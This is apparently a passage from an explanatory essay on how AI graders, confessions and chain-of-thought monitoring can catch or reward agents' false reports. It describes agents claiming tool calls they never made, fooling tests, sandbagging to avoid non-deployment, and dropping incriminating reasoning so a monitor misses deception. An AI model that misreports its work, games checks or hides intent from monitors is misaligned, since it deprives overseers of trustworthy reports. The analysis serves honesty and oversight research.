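| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 49.1 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 52.8 |

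The best average accuracy was 70%, and no grader was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on safety refusals but did slightly worse than guessing on the hard planning tasks. Small differences in the averages mean little, because the set of 51 pairs on safety refusals gets the same weight as the set of 361 on recovery from errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash date from 2025, so newer graders may do better.

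The pairs with unsuitable or missing tools are the most relevant to false reports, because the most common fault in their worse runs is claiming to have used a tool without calling it. These runs are short, at about 1,360 tokens on average, and the grader can see that the call is missing. Even so, the most accurate grader chose correctly in only 76% of these pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy on false claims separately, so some of its mistakes may concern other faults.

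Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than guessing. Few pairs can have been that long, because no single run exceeds about 30,000 tokens and a grader passes 32,000 only when it reads two long runs together. Reward models that score one run at a time lost accuracy more gradually, but Wang and colleagues expect language-model judges to be less reliable without a second run for comparison.

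The graders also tended to reward visible effort. After a tool failed, they gave the agent credit for trying again, even when it repeated an identical call that could only return the same error. When a question needed no tools, they often preferred an agent that used some anyway over one that answered directly. When the user changed the request partway through, weaker graders sometimes preferred the agent that finished the original plan. An agent trained on such scores could learn to pad its runs with useless calls, which would resemble overjustification.

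Better instructions might help a judge catch more failures. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised a scoring rubric so that the judge's verdicts better matched the known outcomes of agent runs. They then tested the rubric on new tasks, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge. On simulated customer-service tasks, the judge passed 17.3% of failed runs with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the new one.

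False passes fell by one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe the drop as roughly half. The difference is only three runs, since the rates match 9 and 6 false passes among 52 failed runs. The two rubrics' overall agreement with the true outcomes did not differ significantly (p = 0.248). On shopping tasks, the new rubric ranked the runs somewhat better, but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. The method is worth testing on a larger scale, although it requires some runs with known outcomes, which are hard to get for the tasks where developers most need a judge.

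An agent's own text, which is part of its trajectory, can sway a judge even when the judge also has the tool results. A program can extract the deciding facts for the judge, as one did for OverclaimBench. This is meant to reduce both the text's influence and the amount the judge has to read, but the program's designers have to know in advance which facts matter.

Neither group trained a policy on its judges' scores, so these results don't show whether giving the grader the trajectory leads to more honest reports. The booking experiment gives some evidence on this, since training with a judge that saw the tool calls stopped the false confirmations but not the evasive replies.

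### When a false report pays

A grader can remove the incentive to lie without catching every false report. How many it has to catch depends on what else it rewards, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation uses a model and numbers invented for illustration, not taken from any of the studies.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either claim success or admit the failure. A false claim earns 1 if the grader misses it and −c if the grader detects it, which happens with probability d. An honest admission earns a. The false claim's average reward is

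(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−c) = 1 − d(1 + c).

The false claim pays if this is more than a, which means

d < (1 − a) / (1 + c).

| Reward for admitting failure (a) | Penalty for a detected false claim (c) | A false claim pays if the grader detects fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 35% |

In the first row, the grader gives 0 to both an admission and a detected lie, so lying earns a higher average reward than admitting unless the grader catches every false claim. Many task rewards work this way, giving 1 for apparent success and 0 for everything else. Improving the grader lowers the average reward for lying but doesn't make honesty earn more than lying. If admissions instead earn 0.3 and detected lies lose 1, honesty earns more once the grader detects just over 35% of false claims.

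A developer with these rewards could therefore save money by checking only some of the logs. If a grader reads the full log in 40% of runs, chosen at random, and detects 90% of the false claims in those runs, d is 0.36, barely above the threshold. The developer would want a larger margin, because d can fall during training as the policy learns which false claims the grader misses.

The developer can't choose a very large penalty c either, because graders sometimes mistake true reports for false ones. Let f be the probability that the grader treats a true report of success as false. A true report then earns 1 − f(1 + c) on average. With c = 10 and f = 0.1, this is −0.1, so an agent that has finished its task would score higher by saying that it failed.

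To discourage false claims without also discouraging true ones, c has to satisfy

(1 − a)/d − 1 < c < (1 − a)/f − 1.

This is possible only if d is greater than f. If a true and a false report are identical and the grader sees only the report, d and f are equal, and no combination of penalty and admission reward can work. Showing the grader the trajectory helps because it can raise d above f. Whether the difference is enough to give honesty the higher reward then depends on how the developer sets the rewards.

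Rewarding admissions creates the opposite risk, that the agent gives up too early. Suppose it would succeed with probability p, would admit any failure honestly, and loses k points for the extra work, for example through a length penalty. Trying earns p + (1 − p)a − k on average, and giving up immediately earns a. The agent benefits from trying only if

p(1 − a) > k.

With k = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the model should try whenever its chance of success is above about 14%. If a is 0.8, it should give up unless the chance is above 50%. Training on tasks known to be impossible, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, avoids this trade-off on those tasks because no effort would succeed. On ordinary tasks, the developer has to set a high enough to make honesty worthwhile, but not so high that the model leaves easy tasks undone.

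The grader must also recognise false excuses. If it rewards any agent that says "I don't have the right tools", an agent that has them can earn the reward without trying the task. Wang and colleagues found a related weakness. When an agent should have refused a request for safety reasons, the graders often preferred one that blamed missing tools to one that refused on principle, and treated the excuse as transparency. A developer who rewards admissions should therefore check them against the tool list and the log, just as the grader checks claims of success.

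### Confessions

In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers moved the reward for candour to a separate output. They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when instructed to in a system message. In the confession, the model lists every stated or implied instruction that its last answer should have followed, analyses whether it did, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

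A separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This score affects only the confession. The main answer is scored separately, and confessing doesn't change that score, so a model that cheats and admits it can earn both rewards. The design also avoids rewarding the model for giving up, since admitting failure doesn't raise the main score.

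The confession's grader doesn't need an answer key. To judge accuracy, it presumably receives the conversation and the main answer, but OpenAI's post doesn't specify whether it also gets tool results or the model's reasoning. Without the tool log, a grader couldn't check an agent's claim in its confession that it had read all 240 files.

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions, exploiting a test or inventing facts. On average, the probability that the model misbehaved and didn't confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all runs, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed is higher. If the model misbehaved in half the runs, for example, that share would be 8.8%.

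OpenAI reports that most of the cases confessions missed came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions would therefore do little for an agent that mistakenly believes it has read every file. They also don't prevent the original misbehaviour. Unless someone requests the confession and acts on it, the user still gets the false report, and the main grader still rewards it.

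### Why a confession might be harder to fake

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that even if a model can fool the main grader, honesty is the easier way to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating maximises its main reward. In its confession, it can either deny the cheating or show how it fooled the tests. If a denial fools the confession's grader half the time, confessing earns more as long as the grader can verify an honest confession more than half the time.

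This is the earlier threshold with c = 0 and a equal to the average reward for an honest confession. If the grader accepts 90% of honest confessions, a denial earns more reward on average than a confession only when the grader detects fewer than 10% of denials. Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to do well because checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

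OpenAI tested this by using the same weak model to grade both outputs. The tasks required text in which each sentence had a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right.

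During training, the weak grader's accuracy ratings rose, while a stronger evaluator found that the answers' true accuracy fell. The confessions improved over the same period, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the word limits, although the confession grader was no better at counting words than the main grader.

This is good evidence that a fallible grader can train honest confessions while also training misleading answers. But this grader counted badly, and all the evidence it needed was in the answer. Once a confession points to a particular sentence, even a grader that counts badly can check it. When the evidence is in a hidden tool log, the grader can learn from a confession where to look but still can't read the log.

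The argument also applies less well to short lies such as "I read all the files", because Barak and colleagues compare honesty with inventing an elaborate lie. Asking the model to support each part of its confession with evidence should help, because it would then have to describe files it had never opened. But a grader without the files might not notice that the descriptions were invented, as happened with the quotations in the QuALITY experiment. Testing confessions on OverclaimBench would show whether the method works for this kind of claim.

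Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit that it had failed a specific objective, where it would previously have said it was unsure. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model learns that the developer won't deploy it if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to stay below the limit.

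Since the method doesn't need an answer key, OpenAI could apply it to all its training tasks instead of a special set of honesty tests. A model would then have less opportunity to learn to be candid only when it recognises a test. But so far OpenAI has described the method as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

A model's private reasoning often contains the best evidence of whether it meant to mislead. The OpenAI paper *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o was much better at spotting reward hacking by coding agents when it could read their reasoning, a result similar to that of the GPT-5.6 tests. This is an argument for giving the reasoning to the training grader as well.

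However, the model writes its own reasoning and can change it without changing anything else. Suppose the agent whose database import stopped after 840 of 1,200 records writes in its reasoning, "The check never ran, but I'll say it did." A grader that reads this can penalise the false report. The agent can avoid the penalty by reporting the failure, or by leaving out that sentence and lying as before. Training would reinforce either change, and the second might be easier to learn. If the agent learned the second, a monitor looking for deception in its reasoning would find less of it, although its reports would be no more honest.

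OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that omits it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, recommend that automated graders not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. They also recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions and tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts. Monitors can still read the reasoning, but what they find doesn't go into the reward.

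Developers have found this rule difficult to follow. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases at Anthropic:

- A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- A separate error affected a much smaller number of episodes for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
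- Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided clearly whether to avoid this.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI in the same essay for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake with the GPT-5.4 models.

Redwood suggests that Anthropic would probably have found the larger error by reading the exact grader input for 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes were affected, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one of them. For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be only about 1%. Redwood also proposes an automated check, in which a program changes only the reasoning in a stored run and tests whether the score changes.

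The same check could detect when evidence is missing from the grader's input. A developer could change a tool result from "success" to "error", keep the agent's claim of success and score the run again. If such changes almost never affected the score, either the grader wasn't receiving the tool results or it was ignoring them. In the QuALITY experiment, replacing the story would have left the reward models' scores unchanged, revealing that the story was missing from their input.

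It is unclear how much harm the accidents did. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main reason. In its review of OpenAI's mistake, Redwood Research notes that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. A rare effect could still matter if, for example, the model had mentioned a desire for power in one in every thousand of those trajectories and learned to stop because the grader scored them lower. The reviewer considers this kind of outcome plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

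Hiding the reasoning from the grader doesn't protect it completely. The review notes that training on a model's outputs can still change how it reasons. OpenAI also trains some models on text from earlier models, which could pass on a habit of leaving things out.

### Showing the actions without the reasoning

A grader can check most claims about an agent's work without seeing the agent's private reasoning. The tool log shows whether the agent ran a test, opened a file or received an error. The environment produces the tool results, so an agent can't get a passing test result into an intact log just by claiming that the test passed. It would have to run a command that produces that result, and fixing the code is one way to get it.

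Agents can still manipulate the log through the commands they choose. The agent in the driver example discarded its error messages, and an agent graded by some of Wang and colleagues' judges could make pointless calls to look thorough. But these commands also appear in the log, so a grader can learn to distrust them, and a developer can have the system record errors that the agent tries to discard.

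In practice, an agent's actions can't always be cleanly separated from its reasoning. Wang and colleagues gave their graders the agent's thoughts together with its actions. This is harmless in a benchmark of finished runs, but a developer who used the same input for training would be grading the reasoning. Some models also do part of their thinking in the visible output, and Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's do. The grader would still score that thinking even if the developer removed the private reasoning from its input.

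A grader that sees the log but not the reasoning can still miss doubts that appear only in the reasoning. A confession could reveal such a doubt without putting training pressure on the reasoning, but its grader would have little evidence that the doubt existed. Barak and colleagues also caution that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly and never mention a problem that nobody asked about.
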